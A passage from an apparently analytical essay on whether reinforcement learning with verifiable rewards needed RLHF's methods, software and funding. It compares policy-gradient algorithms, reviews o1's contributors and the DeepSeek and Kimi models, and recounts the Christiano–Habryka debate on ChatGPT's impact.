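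Xiong and colleagues ran a similar comparison with verifiable rewards. They tuned each method separately and averaged the accuracy over three mathematics benchmarks.

| Training | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23.6% | 13.1% |
| Imitating correct answers | 52.3% | 25.9% |
| The same, with clipped ratios | 56.1% | 27.6% |
| REINFORCE | 53.9% | 24.2% |
| PPO | 52.5% | 26.9% |
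| GRPO | 56.3% | 28.4% |
| REINFORCE without uniform groups | 56.4% | 28.5% |

REINFORCE achieved 93 percent of GRPO's improvement on the Qwen model and 73 percent on the Llama model. Imitating correct answers, which is close to what STaR did in 2022, came within 4 points of GRPO on both models.

This version of REINFORCE had no baseline. Right answers earned +1 and wrong ones −1, so when all four answers to a problem were wrong, training pushed the model away from all of them. Xiong and colleagues found that these groups caused most of the harm. The run in the last row of the table left out every group whose answers were all right or all wrong, and that was enough to match GRPO. Dividing by the standard deviation added almost nothing.

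One of their results is hard to reconcile with this explanation. Subtracting the group's average reward also gives uniform groups an advantage of zero, but it didn't improve the reward in their test on the Llama model. Chen and colleagues raised pass@256 by training only on problems that the model had failed in all eight attempts. Pass@256 measures the range of problems a model can solve rather than its average accuracy, so both findings may be right, but it is still unclear when wrong answers help.

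The comparison in *A Minimalist Approach* is also an imperfect test of the 1992 method, because its REINFORCE runs kept PPO's clipping and used verl. It shows that RLVR can work without a critic or a group baseline, but not that it can work without any methods or software from RLHF.

Other recent work supports the same conclusion. *REINFORCE++* (2025) scales rewards across the whole batch rather than within groups. In an RLHF test, it scored 46.7 with one sample per prompt, while GRPO scored 46.8 with four.

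The quality of the base model, to which RLHF's methods contributed little, mattered far more than the algorithm. With the same algorithm, more pretraining raised OLMo-2's gain from negligible to nearly 80 points. The policy-gradient methods that Xiong and colleagues compared on a fixed model ended within about 4 points of one another.

The table lists each part with its sources and the evidence on whether RLVR needs it.

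| Part | What RLHF contributed | Other source | Does RLVR need it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient estimator | Nothing new | REINFORCE, 1992; used on text by 2015 | Yes, or a loop that imitates correct answers |
| Group baseline | Brought it to large language models | Route planning and captioning, 2019–2020 | Helpful; REINFORCE without one gets most of the gain |
| PPO's clipping | Showed that it works on pretrained models | Robotics and games, 2017 | Only with several updates per batch, and the evidence is mixed |
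| KL penalty | Made it standard for language models | Music and molecules, 2016; KL control before that | No; DAPO and others leave it out |
| Reward model | Its central contribution | Ratings of translations, 2016–2018 | Not for checkable answers; yes for style and open-ended requests |
| Instruction-tuned start | Models that follow instructions and formats | Supervised training on worked solutions | Not for mathematics with a strong base model; very useful for chat |
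| Training software | TRL, OpenRLHF and verl | Game systems, for scheduling but not for very large models | Yes, but it doesn't have to come from RLHF |

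## Arguments over whether the other lineages would have been enough

Nearly every part of RLVR had a source outside human-feedback research, but someone still had to combine them. Whether anyone would have done so without RLHF, and how soon, depends on what researchers thought worth trying and who would have paid for the computers. Some of the best evidence comes from the people who built the first reasoning models, and more comes from a dispute among AI safety researchers in early 2023, two months after ChatGPT's release.

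### The case that they would have been enough

Someone who thinks the other lineages would have been enough could argue that every essential part of RLVR existed outside RLHF research and that weak base models held it back. Researchers were already combining the parts by 2022, and after OpenAI showed a working reasoning model, other laboratories produced similar recipes within months. If all of that is right, RLHF was one route to a method that people would soon have found without it.

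The claim about parts is weakest for training software, because human-feedback teams built most of the open-source tools. But OpenAI had people who had learned large-scale reinforcement learning from games. In *Jakub and Szymon*, Sam Altman credits Jakub Pachocki and Szymon Sidor with scaling up reinforcement learning when the conventional wisdom was that it didn't scale, which led to the company's Dota 2 results. They also led the pretraining of GPT-4 and built much of OpenAI's research infrastructure. So at least one laboratory had engineers who knew both large-scale reinforcement learning and very large language models, and who had gained most of their experience outside RLHF.

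Łukasz Kaiser, one of the leaders of the o1 project, supports the claim about base models in *Learning Powerful Models* (2025). He traces OpenAI's interest in reasoning to a graph of scores on GSM8K, a set of school math problems. Between GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, the company's models were solving about 35 percent of them. Extending the curve suggested that reaching 60 percent would take hundreds of trillions of parameters, and the internet didn't hold enough text to train a model that big. The researchers therefore looked for a way to make models more capable without making them bigger, and let them write out their reasoning before answering. Kaiser adds that this training has to start from a pretrained model that already has some idea how to reason, such as GPT-4.

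However, OpenAI finished pretraining GPT-4 in August 2022 and didn't preview o1 until September 2024. If GPT-4 was a good enough base for a reasoning model, the lack of one can't explain that two-year gap. OpenAI presumably spent much of that time finding a method that worked and making it run at scale, and tools from RLHF could have shortened that work.

Lambert gives three reasons why reinforcement learning works on language models now:

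- training is more stable, because the tools and recipes have matured;
- base models are good enough;
- mathematics and code provide clear rewards.

Clear rewards can't explain the timing, since Liang and colleagues were already rewarding correct database answers in 2016. Better base models owe little to RLHF's methods. Lambert also reports a finding from the Chinese company Xiaomi that the share of mathematics and code in a model's earlier training limits what reinforcement learning can achieve. Stability is therefore the reason that can be credited most to RLHF.

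Researchers were already combining the parts, but the early combinations were weak. CodeRL had the whole loop in 2022 and solved about one problem in 50, while STaR reached 10.7 percent on GSM8K. OpenAI's internal work is stronger evidence that people would have kept trying. Bob McGrew, OpenAI's former head of research, recalls in Sequoia Capital's *The Breakthroughs Needed for AGI Have Already Been Made* that the company was beginning to experiment with test-time compute, meaning extra computation before a model answers, around the time of GPT-3 in 2020. It started developing the idea of reasoning in earnest in 2021. The project therefore predates ChatGPT but not OpenAI's work on human feedback, which began in 2017. McGrew doesn't say how much reinforcement learning those first experiments involved.

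### Who built o1

OpenAI credits 21 people as foundational contributors to o1's reasoning research and seven as its leaders. Their earlier work covers most of the lines of research that contributed to RLVR.

| Contributor | Role on o1 | Earlier work |
|---|---|---|
| Jakub Pachocki and Szymon Sidor | Leaders | Dota 2, GPT-4 pretraining |
| Łukasz Kaiser | Leader | Co-invented the Transformer |
| Wojciech Zaremba | Leader | Robotics; co-wrote the 2015 paper on MIXER |
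| Liam Fedus | Leader | ChatGPT |
| Ilya Sutskever | Foundational contributor | AlphaGo, GPT-f |
| Noam Brown | Foundational contributor | Poker |
| Ilge Akkaya | Foundational contributor | Robotics |
| Hunter Lightman | Foundational contributor | Mathematical reasoning |
| Karl Cobbe and Vineet Kosaraju | Foundational contributors | GSM8K and its verifiers; WebGPT |
| Shengjia Zhao | Foundational contributor | ChatGPT |

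Through the MIXER paper, Zaremba is a direct link to the early work on rewarding generated text.

Other entries in the o1 credits link the model to RLHF. OpenAI used human feedback to train WebGPT, a version of GPT-3 that answered questions by searching the web. Four of WebGPT's 18 authors, as listed by the podcast TalkRL, appear in the o1 credits. So do Mia Glaese, Nat McAleese and Maja Trębacz, the first three authors listed on DeepMind's 2022 paper about Sparrow, a chatbot trained on human preferences. But the credits don't include Christiano, Ziegler, Stiennon or Ouyang, who were first authors on OpenAI's main human-feedback papers. Christiano, at least, had left the company by then.

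People with RLHF experience helped build o1, but accounts of the idea's origin emphasize other people. Altman says Pachocki and Sidor drove the initial ideas with Sutskever and Kaiser. None of the four is known mainly for work on human feedback. Jerry Tworek, who led the project overall, joined OpenAI in 2019. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's former top researcher says Google caught up because OpenAI stumbled*, he worked on the approach under its earlier names, Q-Star and Strawberry.

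Soon after the project's release, Brown, Akkaya and Lightman described it in Sequoia Capital's *Noam Brown, Ilge Akkaya & Hunter Lightman of OpenAI's o1 Research Team*. Brown had worked on poker, where programs play much better if they can compute for longer before acting. The search methods were specific to each game. The tree search that worked for Go, for example, didn't work for poker. Brown wanted an equally useful method for language models, which at the time answered almost immediately.

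The researchers wanted a model that could notice a mistake and go back, and they discussed at length how to build that in. Eventually they tried letting the model think for longer, partly as a baseline, and it started doing this without being designed to. Lightman, who had spent most of two and a half years on mathematics, became convinced when a model trained this way beat all the specialized systems the team had built. Its written reasoning included remarks such as "Wait, this is wrong", which he had doubted he would ever see from a model that only predicts the next token.

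None of these accounts describes human feedback as a source of the idea. But the speakers were explaining their motives, and OpenAI has never published the algorithm or the code behind o1. The team could have taken inspiration from games and mathematics and still have run the experiments on software that colleagues wrote for RLHF.

McGrew also counts reasoning among the basic ideas behind increasingly intelligent systems, along with Transformers, large-scale pretraining and the ability to handle images and other media. He describes the rest of post-training as work on a model's personality. That is a fair description of what RLHF does for users, but it leaves out the tools that RLHF passed on.

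### DeepSeek and Kimi k1.5

DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi k1.5, a reasoning model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, both appeared on 20 January 2025, four months after OpenAI previewed o1. Lambert describes Kimi's method as reinforcement learning in the style of PPO or GRPO on Chinese and English reasoning problems. Moonshot filtered and scheduled the problems by difficulty to keep them useful as the model improved. It also gradually raised the maximum answer length, which let the model learn long reasoning while discouraging it from thinking longer than it needed to. Moonshot published a detailed report but didn't release the model's weights.

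Most of this probably wasn't independent discovery. By September 2024, it was widely known that a language model trained with reinforcement learning to write long reasoning could do very well at mathematics. Knowing that a method works saves a laboratory from spending years on alternatives that don't. McGrew describes what happened as diffusion from OpenAI to Google, DeepSeek and Anthropic, and Lambert calls R1 a surprisingly fast replication of o1. The recipes may also resemble each other because the teams had learned from the same RLHF papers.

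DeepSeek's earlier work is better evidence. *DeepSeekMath*, which described GRPO and its gains on mathematics, came out seven months before the o1 preview, and ReFT had rewarded correct answers a month before *DeepSeekMath*. Both teams therefore saw promise in the approach without o1's example, but they used algorithms that had reached them through RLHF. Their work shows that other researchers would probably have arrived at reasoning models without OpenAI's example, but not that they would have done so without human-feedback research.

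Kimi k1.5 is harder to use as evidence either way, because its recipe shows what Moonshot had done by January 2025 but not how far the company had got before it saw o1.

### The case that they would have taken much longer

Those who disagree accept that the necessary techniques existed but doubt that anyone would have pursued them. Early results had discouraged the field, and human-feedback research showed that reinforcement learning on large language models was stable and worth paying for. The people who later built reasoning models also trained in human-feedback research, and revenue from its products paid for their computers.

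Researchers did lose interest. Brown recalls that deep reinforcement learning was "the hot thing" from about 2015 until 2018 or 2019, when he was a doctoral student. Then GPT-3 and other language models succeeded without it, and many people moved to other subjects or lost faith in it. The weak results in translation probably contributed, but Brown's explanation is that after AlphaZero many researchers saw learning from human data as an impurity, so they paid little attention to what a model could learn from huge amounts of text.

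Brown describes o1, which came nearly two years after ChatGPT, as the result that showed deep reinforcement learning had a place after all. On this account, RLHF didn't do much to restore confidence in it. People outside OpenAI may have seen InstructGPT and ChatGPT mainly as successes for language models.

Human-feedback researchers had an unusual reason to persist. In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Paul Christiano (2023) recalls that he and Alec Radford built a prototype in mid-2017 with the recurrent language models of the time, but it didn't look promising enough to scale up. He and Geoffrey Irving kept going because they saw RLHF as a first step toward more ambitious methods of supervising AI, such as having two models debate before a human judge. Irving's larger team finished its first project on language models in 2019, after building much of the infrastructure it needed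 while GPT-2 was still in development. A team that cared only about benchmark scores might have stopped after the prototype.

But researchers outside human feedback persisted too. By 2020, Polu and Sutskever were training GPT-f on its own proofs. Brown says that much of the research behind o1 didn't work either, and that OpenAI's leaders kept investing through the early setbacks because they believed something in this direction had to work. Kaiser's graph gave them a reason to keep investing that was unrelated to chatbots.

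Christiano's history also shows that the two kinds of reward were close at the start. In 2017 he considered first using feedback from a program, to show that a model could learn from a practical amount of feedback. His manager, Dario Amodei, persuaded him that going straight to human judgments would be more convincing.

The claim about stability is partly right. Later teams got working recipes and shared libraries from RLHF, which is most of what Lambert means by mature tools, but RLHF didn't solve the problems specific to long reasoning. When the Chinese company MiniMax trained its M1 model, it found that the software generating the text and the software training on it gave different probabilities for the same tokens. This made training unstable until the company computed the network's last layer at higher numerical precision. In the Allen Institute for AI's Olmo 3 project, the training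 chips sat idle about 75 percent of the time because generating the long answers took much longer than learning from them. Reasoning teams had to deal with such problems themselves, and without RLHF's tools they would have faced more of them at once.

The credits for o1 support the claim about staff up to a point. Cobbe and Kosaraju worked on human feedback, but they also worked on mathematics, which gave them another route to the same subject. Zhao and Fedus came to o1 from ChatGPT. Without RLHF, people like them would probably have worked on some other way of improving language models. Scientific American interviewed another contributor, Alexander Wei, whose team at OpenAI was called MathGen, so the company also had staff working specifically on mathematics.

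The claim about money is the hardest to assess. ChatGPT's revenue can't have paid for GPT-4's pretraining, which ended three months before ChatGPT's release. OpenAI had been planning for larger models for years. In Y Combinator's *Building Dota Bots That Beat Pros*, Greg Brockman predicted that faster hardware would let researchers scale up neural networks and see qualitatively different behaviour. But OpenAI thanks Microsoft for the computing infrastructure behind o1, and Microsoft announced a much larger investment in the company in January 2023, just after ChatGPT became popular.

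A Chinese hedge fund, High-Flyer, funded DeepSeek, not chatbot customers. The reinforcement learning run for R1-Zero was cheap, so a laboratory that already has a strong base model can afford this final step without a popular product. But it needs a popular product or a patient investor to pay for the base model and the failed experiments. The chatbot boom also affected DeepSeek, since High-Flyer set it up as a separate company in 2023.

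### The dispute over ChatGPT

Christiano wrote his post to answer people in AI safety who thought RLHF had done harm by speeding up AI. He argued that RLHF wasn't very important commercially at the time, because imitating good examples worked nearly as well and other makeshift techniques could fix many of a language model's obvious faults. He also thought that the more valuable RLHF became, the more certain it was that someone would have developed it anyway. In a footnote he added later, he guessed that his work at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020 had sped up AI progress by a few tenths of a percent over that period and brought powerful AI perhaps a few days closer.

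His main critic was Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, the forum where the post appeared. Habryka thought that ChatGPT had done as much for AI development as an investment of about $10 billion, by setting off a race between Google and Microsoft and raising OpenAI's value. He attributed most of ChatGPT's success to RLHF, which he considered its only substantial difference from GPT-3. He also doubted that others would have done the same work soon, since only OpenAI and Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees had founded, had set up an RLHF pipeline. But DeepMind had published Sparrow two months before ChatGPT. Irving, who had moved there from OpenAI, was one of its authors, so it isn't a clear case of independent work.

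Christiano replied that ChatGPT surprised people because they hadn't noticed how much language models had improved, and because it was built for conversation and easy to try. He thought that a version trained to imitate good dialogues would have had a very similar effect. Another participant also pointed to the free, simple chat interface. Christiano thought that John Schulman would have turned to language models after GPT-3 anyway and developed RLHF or something equally good. Kara Manke of UC Berkeley reports that Schulman led the reinforcement learning team that developed ChatGPT. Habryka wasn't persuaded, because Schulman also cared about safety and might have held back if someone had convinced him that RLHF would speed up commercialization.

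They tried to settle the technical question by comparing two OpenAI models. The company had trained text-davinci-003 with PPO against a reward model, and text-davinci-002 by supervised fine-tuning. Christiano thought text-davinci-003 was only modestly better. But the supervised model had learned from outputs that human reviewers rated highly, so both models depended on human judgment. The comparison is some evidence about the value of PPO and a reward model, but very little about what would have happened without human feedback. The two models may also have had different pretraining data.

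A few weeks later, Microsoft's Bing chatbot, known as Sydney, became another case in the argument. It behaved badly enough in public that Habryka called it economically unviable. He believed that Microsoft had trained it without RLHF, which was another forum member's guess. One commenter blamed poor training instead, because Sydney repeated itself in ways that older models without RLHF did not. Another suggested that RLHF does little to improve a model's good answers but a lot to prevent bad ones. This seems the most plausible reading, and preventing bad answers would matter a great deal to a company selling a chatbot to the public.

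The disagreement about money was smaller than it had looked. Habryka was counting all investment in AI, which he put at $200 billion to $500 billion for 2023. Christiano accepted that ChatGPT might have added $10 billion to that, or 2 to 5 percent. He estimated that without ChatGPT's release, highly capable AI would have arrived one to four weeks later, while Habryka estimated 8 to 16 weeks. Both made these estimates within months of the release, before most of the later investment.

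Christiano and Habryka were arguing about chatbots, and neither discussed reasoning models. If Christiano was right, something like ChatGPT would have appeared without RLHF, and the money would have come with it; if Habryka was right, removing RLHF would have delayed both. Neither view implies that RLVR needed RLHF's methods. RLHF may have been commercially valuable because it could prevent embarrassing replies, which has little to do with whether a model can solve an equation.

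In the discussion of *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, a critic argued that Christiano's work could have made no difference if others would have developed RLHF anyway. Christiano answered that doing things sooner matters, and that most advances in science and engineering only make things happen sooner. The same point applies to reasoning models, since showing that RLVR would have been developed without RLHF doesn't settle how much time RLHF saved.

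### Three ways to remove RLHF

People who disagree about this history may be imagining different things when they imagine it without RLHF.

The smallest change would be to remove only the preference data, so that developers had the same algorithms, software and money but no human comparisons of model outputs. Reasoning models for mathematics and code would probably still have arrived at about the same time. DeepSeek came close to running this experiment with R1-Zero, which was strong at solving problems but unpleasant to use. The remaining doubt is whether chatbot answers in its pretraining text influenced the result.

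A larger change would be to remove the human-feedback research itself, from the 2017 paper by Christiano and colleagues through InstructGPT. PPO, REINFORCE and the STaR loop would still exist, but someone would have had to show that reinforcement learning works on a large pretrained model and write the software to do it. This took OpenAI's human-feedback team about two years, from the 2017 prototype to the results of 2019, but the team spent much of that time waiting for better language models. A team that started with GPT-3 or GPT-4 could have moved faster. But OpenAI's reasoning project took about three years even with those tools available. A delay of several months to two years seems reasonable, though the historical record isn't enough to determine the figure.

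The largest change would be to remove the industry that grew up around ChatGPT, including its investors, its chips and the many researchers it attracted. Removing RLHF would have this effect only if supervised chatbots would have failed with the public, which Habryka and Christiano disagreed about. Without that industry, OpenAI would still have had GPT-4 and a reasoning project already under way, so it might have reached something like o1 with less money and more time. Moonshot and DeepSeek, both founded in 2023, might not have existed to follow OpenAI, and its method could have stayed inside one or two companies for years.
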